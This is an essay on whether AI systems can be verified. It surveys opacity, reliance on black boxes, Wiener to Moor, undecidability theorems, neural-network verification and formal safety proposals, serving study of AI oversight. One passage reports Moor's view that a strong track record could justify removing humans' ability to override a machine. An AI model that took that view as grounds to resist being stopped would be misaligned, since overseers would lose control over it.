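# Whether AI systems are too complex to verify, and how relying on them compares with relying on other opaque systems

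## The argument from complexity and the reply from existing trust

Verifying an AI system means establishing, by a stated method and with a stated degree of confidence, that it meets a specific requirement. The requirement can be narrow (a program never overwrites a patient's record) or broad (a system gives sound medical advice). Engineers verify aircraft software, regulators verify medicines and accountants verify company books, using different methods and standards. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued about whether anyone can verify a learning machine since about 1960, when checkers programs had begun to beat their programmers.

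Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, answer questions through an enormous number of small arithmetic steps. They are *opaque*, meaning that their users cannot follow the steps from input to output. Some people conclude that nobody can check whether an AI system keeps making sensible decisions. Others point out that people already rely on other opaque systems, such as other people's minds, a specialist's judgement, drugs whose mechanism nobody knows and software that no one person has read, mostly with good results.

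Here, an *audit* means people examining how a system reaches its decisions, rather than whether those decisions turn out well. A decision is *reasonable* if an informed person could defend it given its purpose, even where no single answer is correct, as with a prison sentence or a mark on an essay. *Reliance* means acting on a system's output without confirming it oneself.

### Two arguments

The argument from complexity runs:

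1. An AI system is too complex for people to audit.
2. Only an audit can show that the system's decisions stay reasonable over time.
3. So nobody can show that an AI system's decisions stay reasonable over time.

The reply from existing trust runs:

1. People justifiably rely on many systems that they cannot audit.
2. AI systems are relevantly similar to those systems.
3. So complexity alone is no bar to justified reliance on AI systems.

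The two conclusions can both be true, because one is about what people can show and the other is about what they may rely on. A traveller is probably justified in following a stranger's directions, even though he could show little about the stranger. The arguments conflict over the claim that only an audit can justify reliance. If patients have good grounds for trusting surgeons they cannot audit, those grounds come from another source, and perhaps the same source could justify trust in AI. The reply therefore depends on how similar the two cases are. Even if it succeeds, it only removes one objection to relying on AI systems and does not give a reason to rely on any particular one.

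An essay in the online magazine Eurozine gives the reply in full. Doctors use general anaesthetics without fully understanding how they work. People used lemons against scurvy for centuries before anyone knew why they helped. A bookseller can explain why they recommended a novel, but what actually led to the recommendation is unclear even to them. The essay traces the idea to the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, who observed in 1964 that every human being uses a brain without knowing its algorithm, and concludes that software should not have to meet a stricter standard than other black boxes. Whether people do hold software to a stricter standard is a separate dispute.

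### From Wiener to Rosenberg

The claim that machines can exceed human understanding began as a claim about time. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. His paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) disputed the assumption that machines produce only what people put into them, so that people can always step in and change their course. Wiener used checkers programs as a counterexample. Game programs at the time scored each possible move by weighing factors such as pieces gained and mobility. The newer ones also stopped from time to time to recalculate which weighting best matched the games they had won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, a program could beat its programmer with tactics the programmer had not foreseen.

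Wiener allowed that people may be able to understand any machine they build eventually, but he worried that the understanding might come long after the machine had finished its task, too late for criticism to change anything. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of bottles he cannot sell before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. An off switch would not have saved him, because he did not know in time that he should use it. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient with healthy muscles falls over because he gets no signals about where his limbs are.

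In this version of the argument, "too complex to audit" means too complex to audit *in time*. This claim is more limited than the unqualified one and easier to defend. People have plenty of time to go through the workings of a system that drafts a twenty-year plan for a railway, but not those of a system that trades shares.

Twelve years later Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought that Wiener's prediction had come true, for reasons that had little to do with machines that learn. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) began with programs he did not object to, such as Dendral and Mathlab, which rested on explicit theories from chemistry and applied mathematics respectively. Unless there is a programming error, a user who thinks Mathlab has produced a wrong result must be disagreeing with a definite piece of mathematics, which they can look up. By contrast,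 he called the programs on which governments and armies relied "enormous patchworks of programming techniques strung together to make them work". Teams assembled them over many years, and most of the original programmers had left by the time the programs were in serious use.

Weizenbaum concluded that institutions make decisions by rules that no one knows explicitly and no one can change, because any substantial modification of a system that nobody understands will very likely break it. He also objected on moral grounds that the Pentagon's systems had no author to imagine, so nobody answered for "what the machine says" and nobody had a basis for challenging it. When his father used to settle arguments with the words "it is written", Weizenbaum could at least read what was written, imagine its author and disagree.

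Weizenbaum gives little evidence for this. He names target selection systems in Vietnam and war games in the Pentagon, but does not describe how any of them worked or how anyone tried and failed to understand them. The one concrete disaster he cites is a programming error that destroyed 117 high-altitude weather balloons on 11 September 1971. That is good evidence that software can do damage, but it barely supports the claim that nobody can understand large programs, since people evidently traced the damage to its cause.

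Ronni Rosenberg, who wrote her master's thesis under Weizenbaum, connected the lack of understanding to reliance in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980). She argued that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who is using it and for what. An airline reservation system may be clear to the clerk who uses it every day and baffling to the analyst who has to modify it. She considered even MACSYMA, a very large program for solving calculus problems, comprehensible because its users could check its answers against well-established mathematics without knowing anything about its code.

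Where no such theory exists, Rosenberg thought users could either redo the work themselves or accept what the computer gives them. They mostly accept it, for economic reasons. She quoted John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, who argued that an employee cannot justify spending a week doing by hand what a computer does in five minutes. When people do not understand the system, she wrote, their belief in its correctness "reduces to faith". She did not expect technical remedies to change this. A mathematical proof that a program is correct covers only the program, and she thought it at best unjustified to infer from it that the wider system is comprehensible or fit to trust. She also thought that even thorough testing does not settle whether relying on the system is appropriate, which depends on what the system is for and what happens when it fails.

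One of Rosenberg's own cases supports the other side. When Bank of America built its computer system in the late 1960s, the designers discovered that no organised body of rules governed banking. Staff had handled unusual cases informally, one at a time, and this had worked, so no formal policy had been necessary. Rosenberg tells the story to show what computerisation destroys. But the old bank's customers had been relying on a decision process that nobody had written down, and it would be odd to call all of that reliance faith, since they had years of dealings with the bank to go on. The claim that such reliance "reduces to faith" leaves out the possibility of having good evidence about a system without understanding it.

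### Moor's reply

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth, had worked out what that evidence might be shortly before Rosenberg finished. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) argued that how well a computer does an intellectual task is an empirical question that people can gather evidence about, and that for most tasks nobody yet knew whether computers would ever match people. He thought both enthusiasts and sceptics were claiming to know the answer in advance.

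Moor counts two kinds of evidence, the track record of past decisions and their outcomes, and the justifications given for the decisions. How much each matters depends on the kind of decision. Under *clear standards*, people can sort every decision (or series of decisions) into correct and incorrect. Moor's example is betting on horses. Each horse either wins or doesn't, and after enough races the bettor's record matters far more than whether he can explain his picks. Under *fuzzy standards*, at least some decisions can't be clearly sorted this way. Nobody can count how many "correct" grades a professor has given, but a colleague can ask why an essay got a B and judge the answer. Justifications matter more as standards get fuzzier, because the record alone shows less.

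Moor used MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on drugs for bacterial infections, to show that a computer could meet fuzzy standards. Physicians often have to start treatment before the laboratory has identified the organism, and experts disagree about the best therapy, so there is frequently no agreed right answer. MYCIN asked the physician about matters such as test results, allergies and kidney function, then recommended a treatment using over 200 rules, each of which linked a set of conditions to a conclusion or an action. It could also display which rules had led to the recommendation and why it had asked for a piece of information, so a physician could judge the advice without knowing how MYCIN had done with earlier patients. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its therapy recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases, which illustrates Moor's point that such a program's performance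 can be measured. The figure measures agreement with experts, not how patients fared, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how often the experts would have accepted one another's recommendations.

Moor wrote that evidence about a computer's internal operation is "not essential, at least not in principle", because good enough performance justifies inferring competence by itself. People judge one another this way all the time. If he is right, the argument from complexity rests on a false premise, that only an audit can show reasonableness. He did grant that looking inside is very useful in practice, especially when a system cannot justify its decisions, and that a program that performs well in general may still contain hidden bugs. The second qualification matters more than he suggested, because a record covers only the situations that have come up. Probably the best reason to insist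 on an audit is that someone who knows how the mechanism works can sometimes predict what it will do in a new situation.

Moor then responded to Weizenbaum's later position, which went further than his 1972 one. Weizenbaum now held that computers might reach correct decisions as judges or psychiatrists, but only "on bases no human being should be willing to accept", because a machine is always an outsider to human affairs. Moor answered that Weizenbaum was confusing lack of information with lack of competence. A physician from abroad may treat the sick better than anyone in the village, and a computer that will never have a bacterial infection may be very good at deciding how to treat one. Moor also found "bases" ambiguous. If it means the machine's internal workings, Weizenbaum had not shown that those must be unacceptable. If it means the justifications a machine could offer, people would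 have to read them to judge whether they are acceptable, and a computer could conceivably support its rulings with detailed precedents or a superb theory of justice.

Moor still thought that "the computer says so" should carry no weight until somebody has rigorously tested the computer's competence at that very task. He gave the example of a company that announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer only listed the fifth of the staff with the least seniority. He also thought that computers should never decide people's basic goals and values, and that people remain responsible for asking about competence, since nobody can sue a computer. But if computer-driven cars cut deaths and injuries, and accidents soared whenever people overrode them, he saw a persuasive case for not allowing the override. He accepted that a good enough record could be a reason to give up the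 ability to stop a machine, whereas Wiener had wanted to be quite sure of the purpose put into any machine that people cannot stop in time.

### Written code and trained networks

Weizenbaum's patchworks and MYCIN were both code that somebody wrote. Most prominent AI systems today are trained neural networks, and both arguments look different when applied to them.

The Eurozine essay illustrates the difference with a filter its author wrote in 2008 to help a Twitter bot spot spammers. The filter used a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than 17 of an account's last 20 tweets contained a link, whether none of them were replies, and whether the account's description contained words like "free" or "bargain". Each yes added a point, each no took one away, and an account with at least three points counted as a spammer. Anyone who doubts a result can go through the list and ask the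 author why she chose 17. With machine learning, the programmer may start with the same features but does not decide how much each one counts. The program starts with random settings, tries them on accounts that people have already labelled as spam or not spam, and adjusts the settings when it gets an answer wrong.

A neural network takes this much further. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each one by a *weight*, adds up the results, applies a simple mathematical function and passes the outcome to the next layer. Training runs examples through the network, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Large models have billions of weights. People write the code that does the multiplying, adding and adjusting, but that code could be much the same for a network that reads X-rays and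 one that grades photographs of fruit. What a network does with a given input depends on weights that training produced and no programmer chose.

A neural network therefore differs from Weizenbaum's patchworks in more than size. Someone once had a reason for each line of a patchwork, even if both the person and the reason were later lost, but nobody ever had a reason for an individual weight in a network. The checkers programs fall in between. Training set their weights, but people had chosen and named the factors, so a reader could at least see how heavily mobility counted. The units in a neural network's middle layers have no such names.

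Some software was already opaque before neural networks arrived. Weizenbaum said of Globus, a simulation of the world economy with about ten thousand lines of code, that he did not think anyone could ever properly understand it. The essay also gives the example of a chess program that contains a written-out tree of every possible move. The program involves no learning and how it works is clear, but checking it by hand would mean going through about 10^120 games.

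Training does weaken one half of Moor's reply, though. MYCIN's explanations listed the rules that had actually produced its advice. A neural network has no such list, and an explanation that accompanies its output may have been produced separately. The Eurozine essay describes software from 2016 that names the bird in a photograph and gives a reason, such as that it is a Kentucky warbler because it is yellow with a black cheek patch and a black crown. But one system identifies the bird, without explanation, and passes the name to another, which selects a suitable description. Moor could answer that a justification can be good regardless of what produced it. That seems right for a single decision, since a sound argument for a grade shows that the grade is defensible. But if the argument had no part in producing the grade, it gives much less reason to expect that the next grade will be defensible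 too.

### What opacity is

Philosophers of science reached the same problem through computer simulations. In the narrow sense given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science*, these are programs that explore the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model step by step. Later writers on AI borrowed their definitions of opacity from Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time (roughly, those that bear on whether the result is justified). It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to that person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

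Someone can overcome ordinary opacity by studying the code, but essential opacity cannot be overcome. Humphreys thought that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque, because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. By definition, a process is opaque to anyone who does not know every relevant element of it, so nearly everything is opaque to nearly everybody. That may be why San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, prefers to treat opacity as a matter of degree.

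Opacity in this sense does not settle whether reliance is justified. Humphreys mentions a long-standing question about whether users of scientific instruments must know what happens between input and output in order to know that the display is accurate. The dispute over audits raises the same question on a larger scale. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, restores Wiener's time limit to the definition, so that opacity is an inability to survey the steps soon enough to help whoever has to decide. He notes that physicists kept using simulations that were inscrutable in practice, and that human minds are often opaque to one another in this way. But he also regards an answer that arrives without surveyable steps as fragile. At the frontier of research, somebody very skilled has to check it, and the checking gets harder and more expensive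 as people understand less of the surrounding field.

Humphreys also gives a reason to doubt that AI is "relevantly similar" to what people already trust. Large scientific collaborations divide their work so that no one member understands all of it, but he insists that opacity in computation has very different sources. The obvious difference is that in a collaboration, someone understands each part and can answer for it. Koskinen focuses on this accountability in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, arguing that scientific communities depend on trust, and that people can trust, in the full sense, only agents who can take responsibility for what they do.

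### Four meanings of "cannot be verified"

People who say that an AI system "cannot be verified" may have any of four things in mind.

They may mean that there is *no proof* that the system meets a specification, an exact statement of what it must or must not do. Theorems about computation do limit what can be proved, though Moor remarked that one such limit, the halting problem (no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop), seems to apply to human beings as well. Somebody also has to write the specification, and Rosenberg pointed out that the intentions behind a program are often unclear.

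They may mean that nobody *understands* how the system gets from input to output. This opacity is all there is to the premise about complexity, and it is separate from the lack of a proof. On Rosenberg's account, a program can be proved correct and still be part of a system that nobody comprehends, while a user of MACSYMA understands it well enough without a proof.

A much stronger claim is that there is *no adequate evidence*, whether from a record, justifications or anything else, that a system will make reasonable decisions. Opacity does not imply this, as the example of lemons shows. But lemons and anaesthetics are easy cases for the reply because they have clear standards of success, such as whether the scurvy clears up. They are little help in judging a system that grades essays, where the standards are less clear. And in some cases we cannot get adequate evidence. Wiener considered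 a learning machine that controls the button in a nuclear war. Humanity would probably be wiped out before the machine had enough experience of real war to learn from, so it would have to learn from war games. A good record in those games is useful evidence only to the extent that their rules reflect real war.

Finally, they may mean that there is *no assurance about the future*. The evidence was good, but the system or the world has since changed. Wiener saw this in chess, where advances in theory make older games a worse guide, so a player has to judge how much of the past still counts. The argument from complexity depends on this sense more than its wording suggests, because it concludes that nobody can show that decisions *stay* reasonable. A record of past decisions is not enough to show this, and neither is an audit if the system keeps learning afterward.

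## What mathematical proof can and cannot establish about an AI system

Unlike any finite amount of testing, a mathematical proof can cover every input a system might receive, including inputs nobody has thought of, so it is the natural thing to ask for when a system is too complex to follow. But several theorems limit what anyone can prove about programs, and some writers on AI safety take them to show that AI systems are unverifiable in principle. Most of these arguments derive from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

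### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem establishes that if the behaviour of some programs has a property and the behaviour of others lacks it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether its behaviour has that property. Behaviour here means whether a program stops on each input and, if it does, what it outputs. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its number of lines, which a simple algorithm can count.

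The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, illustrate the idea with a librarian whose catalogue lists whether each book will have a sequel. One writer looks up his own book and does the opposite of what the catalogue predicts, so the entry will be wrong. An algorithm that predicted halting would fail in the same way, because someone could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code, then loops forever if the algorithm predicts it will stop and stops if the algorithm predicts it will loop.

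Rice's theorem follows from this. Suppose a checker could determine, for every program that might run an insulin pump, whether it ever delivers more than 10 units. For any program A and input w, we could write a pump program that runs A on w, ignores the result, and then delivers 50 units. If A stops on w, the pump delivers an overdose. If A never stops, the pump never gets past its first step and delivers nothing. Checking the pump program would therefore show whether A stops on w, which Turing proved no algorithm can determine for every A and w, so the checker cannot exist. The same construction works for any other property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. A program that never outputs anything either has the property or lacks it, and the overdose can be replaced with a behaviour for which the opposite is true.

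Undecidability means that no checker can give the right answer for every program, but people may still be able to prove that a particular program is safe. Consider a pump program that reads the requested dose and delivers either that dose or 10 units, whichever is smaller. It clearly never delivers more than 10 units, even if the request comes from a neural network with billions of weights that nobody understands. Undecidability doesn't apply to a single program. The program is either safe or unsafe, so one of two trivial algorithms, "always answer safe" and "always answer unsafe", gets it right. The hard part is knowing which, and for that people can look for a proof.

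For any given formal system, there are safe programs that it cannot prove safe. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided and cannot prove its own consistency. Call such a system F, and suppose a pump program searches every proof in F for a contradiction and delivers 50 units if it finds one. If F is consistent, the pump never delivers that dose and is safe, but F cannot prove this. However, an engineer would have to build such a pump deliberately, and a stronger formal system could prove it safe. Engineers choose which programs they build, so it matters much less to them that some safe programs are beyond proof. Melo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can decide whether an *arbitrary* AI system is safe, and recommend constructing systems from parts and operations already proved safe.

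Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has done much to popularise the claim that AI is unverifiable. But in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he grants that people can verify a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe from its source code, and calls such a program "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". His argument is about the worst case, a superintelligent system that keeps improving itself.

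### Who verifies the verifier?

Yampolskiy's more general argument, in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), doesn't depend on Rice's theorem. He argued that a proof is only as trustworthy as whoever or whatever checked it. If a program checked the proof, somebody has to verify that program, then whatever verified it, and so on. The chain typically ends with a single person, whose internal workings nobody can verify with current technology and perhaps nobody ever will. Having a verifier check itself doesn't solve the problem, because an error could make it pass itself as correct. Yampolskiy concluded that verification can make correctness more probable but never certain.

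He applied this to mathematics and ordinary software before he applied it to AI. He cited an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors, and estimates of 2.3 to 50 bugs per thousand lines of code. One computer-generated proof from 2016 takes up 200 terabytes, so no human could check it by reading. He reasoned that an AI system could itself serve as a verifier and that nobody can fully verify verifiers. He concluded that AI is "unverifiable and so potentially unsafe".

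The regress is real, but it rules out very little. Verification, in the sense used here, requires a stated degree of confidence, and nothing can be verified with certainty. Yampolskiy wrote that probabilistic methods should be able to give "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". If they can do that for an AI system, calling the system unverifiable is a bit misleading unless we add that bridges and multiplication tables are unverifiable in the same sense.

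His optimism about rising probabilities depends on the checkers making independent errors. If they do, two checkers that each miss one fault in a hundred will both miss only one in ten thousand. But if both learned the subject from the same flawed textbook, they may miss nearly all the same faults, and the second checker adds almost nothing. A long chain of verifiers can therefore give much less confidence than its length suggests. It helps more to end the chain with a small program that checks each step of a formal proof. Such a program can be short enough for many people to read, even when the proof and the system it is about are huge.

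### Finite machines

Turing's and Rice's results assume unlimited memory, which no real computer has. Melo and colleagues don't think that finite memory helps much by itself, because checking one computer exhaustively would take a much larger one, and checking that would take a larger one still. They rely instead on AI systems that are certain to stop, such as a neural network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers and so stops after a fixed number of steps. If the input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, and an algorithm could in principle run the network on every one and test each output with what they call a *judge function*, which returns "true" if the output is acceptable and "false" otherwise. Whether the network is safe is therefore *decidable*, meaning that some algorithm is guaranteed to answer the question.

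Checking every possible input to a large AI system is impossible in practice. For example, if a language model accepts prompts of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^5000 possible prompts.

Their title attributes the result to halting, but the fixed size of the input matters just as much. Suppose the peculiar pump program is changed so that, given a number n, it checks only the first n candidate proofs in F and then stops. It now halts on every input, but it is still safe on *all* inputs if and only if F is consistent. Guaranteed halting makes safety decidable only if there are finitely many inputs to check.

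Melo and colleagues also describe how easily the guarantee is lost. A language model produces text one token at a time until it produces a special end marker. Nothing ensures that it ever will, so developers cut it off after a set number of steps. If they then build an agent by running the model in a loop, giving it tools and feeding its earlier output back in, the agent may again run forever. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a limited number of steps.

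They suggest running the judge function on each output as it appears and substituting a harmless default for any output it rejects, which takes less work than checking every input. Like the insulin pump, the combined system then meets the requirement by construction, however strange the model inside it. They concede that the main difficulty is defining the judge function. One line is enough for a pump, but nobody knows how to write a judge function for sound medical advice.

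Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in the June preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that the difficulty remains in another form when systems are finite. He argues that no method of verifying artificial general intelligence can be *sound* (it never passes an unsafe system), *complete* (it passes every safe one) and *tractable* (it finishes in a realistic time) all at once. He relies on Rice's and Gödel's theorems for unlimited inputs, and on a 1950 theorem by the Soviet mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot for finite machines. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide, for every logical sentence, whether it holds in all finite structures.

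The proof of Trakhtenbrot's theorem is another reduction from the halting problem. For any program A, one can write a sentence describing a grid of time steps and memory cells that is filled in according to A's instructions and ends with A halting. A finite grid fits this description if and only if A halts. If A never halts, the negation of the sentence is true in every finite structure, so an algorithm that recognised sentences true in every finite structure would solve the halting problem.

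Gumbau Mezquita concedes that an exhaustive search can decide whether one fixed finite system is safe. He objects that a safety guarantee has to cover all possible finite configurations, and that even a single configuration may take far too much computation to check. He gives the example of chess, which has about 10^44 positions. Working backwards from the final positions would in principle find the correct move in each, but no computer could ever finish.

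Neither point does much to weaken the argument of Melo and colleagues, who had already said that exhaustive checking is intractable. Trakhtenbrot's theorem, like Rice's, rules out a general procedure but still allows proofs about individual systems. One short argument proves that the limit on the insulin pump holds on a computer of any size. It is also unclear why the buyer of a system that runs on known hardware would need a guarantee about every possible machine. Gumbau Mezquita answers that a system that rewrites itself might turn into any of them, but this gives no reason to think that proofs about a system with fixed weights are impossible.

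How hard it is to prove something about a chess program depends on the claim. Nobody can prove that a chess program always plays the best move. But a programmer who makes it choose from a list of legal moves can prove that it never plays an illegal one, and the number of possible positions, 10^44, doesn't affect that proof. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges in his conclusion that it is an empirical question whether a particular deployed system ever falls into the gap he identifies.

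### A limit on single decisions?

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, challenges verification in individual cases more directly by considering single decisions of an AI system instead of whole systems. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves. Hasan encodes the input, the AI system's output and the policy it should follow as one string x, and asks when a formal system can prove that x complies with the policy.

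He proves that every formal system that proves only true statements has a threshold for n, above which it cannot prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy, and the complexity of x is greater than n". Suppose it could. Then someone could write a program that searches all proofs in order until it finds a proof of such a statement, and then prints x. The program consists of a fixed part plus the number n, which takes only about log n symbols to write. For large n, the program is therefore much shorter than n symbols. Since it prints x, the complexity of x is less than n, which contradicts the statement just proved.

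Hasan's theorem doesn't support his conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant decisions above a certain complexity. The theorem rules out proving compliance *and* high complexity together, and the obstacle is proving the high complexity. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a formal system cannot prove that the complexity of any specific string exceeds a certain threshold, and adding a claim about compliance cannot make this easier. Proving compliance alone may be trivial. For example, if a policy requires a car to stay below 50 km/h and the input includes hours of noisy camera footage, the input's complexity is enormous, but the verifier only has to check the speed.

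Hasan recommends that each decision carry a *certificate*, extra information that makes the answer easy to check. Here, the certificate would be a proof that the decision complies. But if a formal system really could not prove that some decision complies, there would be no proof in that system to attach. The recommendation is sensible mainly because the conclusion meant to motivate it is wrong.

### Whether the limits single out AI

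None of these theorems is specific to AI. Rice's theorem also applies to payroll software and web browsers. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, describe unverifiability as a corollary of Rice's theorem and think that deductive impossibility results rule out 100% guarantees of security. The same results would rule out such guarantees for a payroll program. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will show undecidable and unpredictable behaviour. But an ordinary phone that can run any program its owner installs is also expressive in this sense, if one ignores its limited memory, and people can still establish many things about phones.

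The theorems also seem to apply to people, as Moor noticed about the halting problem. A person with enough paper and patience can follow the instructions of any program by hand. So no algorithm can predict, for every person and every set of written instructions, whether that person will ever write down a number above 10. Brcic and Yampolskiy make a similar point about Yampolskiy's argument that nobody can fully control AI. The proof relies on self-referential orders, like an order to disobey, and they note that it would also show that nobody can control a human being, or even themselves. They take this as a sign that the notion of control needs more work.

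Yampolskiy would still hold AI to a stricter standard because, as he wrote in 2020, "there is no such thing as partial safety" when the possible harm is human extinction. It seems right for people who share his view of the stakes to want more assurance from AI than from a payroll program. But this reasoning depends on how much damage a system could do, so it applies equally to officers in charge of nuclear weapons, whom nobody has proved safe either. It also doesn't show that certainty is necessary, since refusing to build AI and relying on people instead wouldn't provide it.

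In one respect, mathematical proof is better suited to AI systems than to human experts. To prove something about a system, people need an exact description of it. A neural network's weights and code provide one, but nobody has such a description of a surgeon.

### What a proof about a neural network costs

For a neural network of fixed size, then, the serious obstacle is computing time. Computer scientists call a problem *tractable* if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as its square or cube. *On the computational complexity of ethics* (Stenseke, 2024) illustrates an intractable problem with a salad bar. If ingredients can clash, the only sure way to find the best salad is to consider every combination, and n ingredients allow 2^n − 1 of them. With 30 ingredients and one imagined salad per second, this takes about 34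 years, and each additional ingredient doubles the time.

Proofs about neural networks have the same trouble. Many networks use *ReLU units*, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a network feeds a number x between 0 and 1 into two such units and subtracts one result from the other:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

Suppose a network feeds the same input x to two identical units and subtracts one output from the other. The answer is always 0. *Interval analysis*, a verification method that takes little computation, tracks only the lowest and highest value each unit can have. Here it shows that each unit outputs a value between 0 and 1, so the difference lies between −1 and 1. These bounds are correct but too loose to confirm that the output never exceeds 0.5, because the method doesn't account for both units receiving the same x. In a network with many layers, this looseness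 builds up, often until the bounds are too wide to be useful.

An algorithm can avoid this by keeping track of how each unit depends on x. That is easy when it is clear which side of zero each unit's input is on. If x is between 0 and 1, both units pass x on, and x − x is 0. If x can be anywhere between −1 and 1, the algorithm has to consider positive and negative x separately. The result is x − x in the first case and 0 − 0 in the second, so it is 0 in both. A unit is *undecided* if its input could be on either side of zero, and in the worst case each undecided unit doubles the number of cases. With 300 undecided units there can be 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Good algorithms discard most of these early, since many combinations are impossible, but no known method always does so.

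There is probably no such method. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that determining whether a ReLU network can violate a requirement of this sort is NP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is *NP-complete* if evidence for a "yes" is quick to check and the problem is at least as hard as every other problem with that feature. Here the evidence is an input that makes the network misbehave, which can be checked by running the network. Most computer scientists believe that no tractable algorithm solves NP-complete problems. This result too concerns the worst case, and Katz and colleagues went on to verify real networks from an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that uses 45 networks of 300 ReLU units each. One requirement was that a network should not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

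Verification tools have since become far better, partly thanks to VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020. The 2022 competition included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The tools had to determine whether the network would keep its classification of a given photograph when some pixels changed slightly, in the easiest cases only one pixel. Such small changes leave most units on the same side of zero, so few are undecided, and the network's size overstates the difficulty of the problem. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 already had 175 billion weights in 2020, over a thousand times as many as VGG-16, and people want to know how frontier models will behave on nearly all the prompts they might receive, not just on slight variations of one.

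### Proving the right thing

Even if proofs took no time or effort, somebody would still have to decide what to prove. The requirement on VGG-16 is exact, but it is a substitute for the requirement that the network recognise what is in the picture, which nobody can write down in terms of pixels. A network that labelled every photograph "cat" would pass every test of this kind, because its classification would never change. Yampolskiy quotes the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who warned in 1985 that even if a program is "proven correct", one "cannot be sure that it will do what you intend".

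The lack of an exact specification is most serious for the kind of decision that matters in the argument from complexity, such as grading an essay or setting a prison sentence. Proving that these decisions are reasonable would require an exact statement of which grades or sentences are reasonable, which nobody has, including human judges. People can prove narrower properties, such as that a prison sentence stays below the legal maximum.

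The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different problem in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). An algorithm is an abstract object, so people can prove things about it as they can about triangles. But a program running on a computer is a physical process, in which chips overheat and stray radiation flips bits, and people can learn only from experience whether a particular machine behaves as its description requires. In the passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Fetzer sees no special difficulty in verifying abstract machines, but thinks that physical ones raise the question "How do we verify the verifiers?" A proof about a working system therefore always depends on the physical machine matching the mathematical one. This is usually safe to assume for processors, which manufacturers test heavily, but much less safe when the proof also has to describe the patients, drivers or markets that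 the system affects.

The most ambitious plan for proofs about AI is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, which proposes that powerful AI systems should come with three components. The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, the *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and the *verifier* produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a probability instead of a certainty. The paper sets out a research programme and doesn't present a working system of this kind for a frontier model. Melo and colleagues endorse a related proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to build AI from components with proven safety properties.

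Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that mathematical proofs about AI systems would be about symbols, and that the available models of the physical world are too rough to turn them into strong guarantees about the threats people worry about most. Even with a good model, such guarantees would require precise measurements of the situation in which the system acts. This objection seems mostly right for broad requirements, such as that a new molecule be harmless, because nobody has a model of the human body that would allow such a proof. It is weaker for narrow requirements. To guarantee that a laboratory robot never opens a certain freezer, engineers need a model of the robot's arm and the door, but not of any biology.

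The seL4 microkernel shows how much people can prove about complex software when they can specify exactly what it should do. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what other programs may do with the hardware. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that the roughly 8,700 lines of C code in seL4 do what its specification requires, for every possible input. The proof took about 20 person-years. Testing had already found 16 defects in the code, and the proof effort found another 144. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some 600 lines of assembly code were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors, but nobody can prove that the hardware is free of physical faults, which is consistent with Fetzer's argument.

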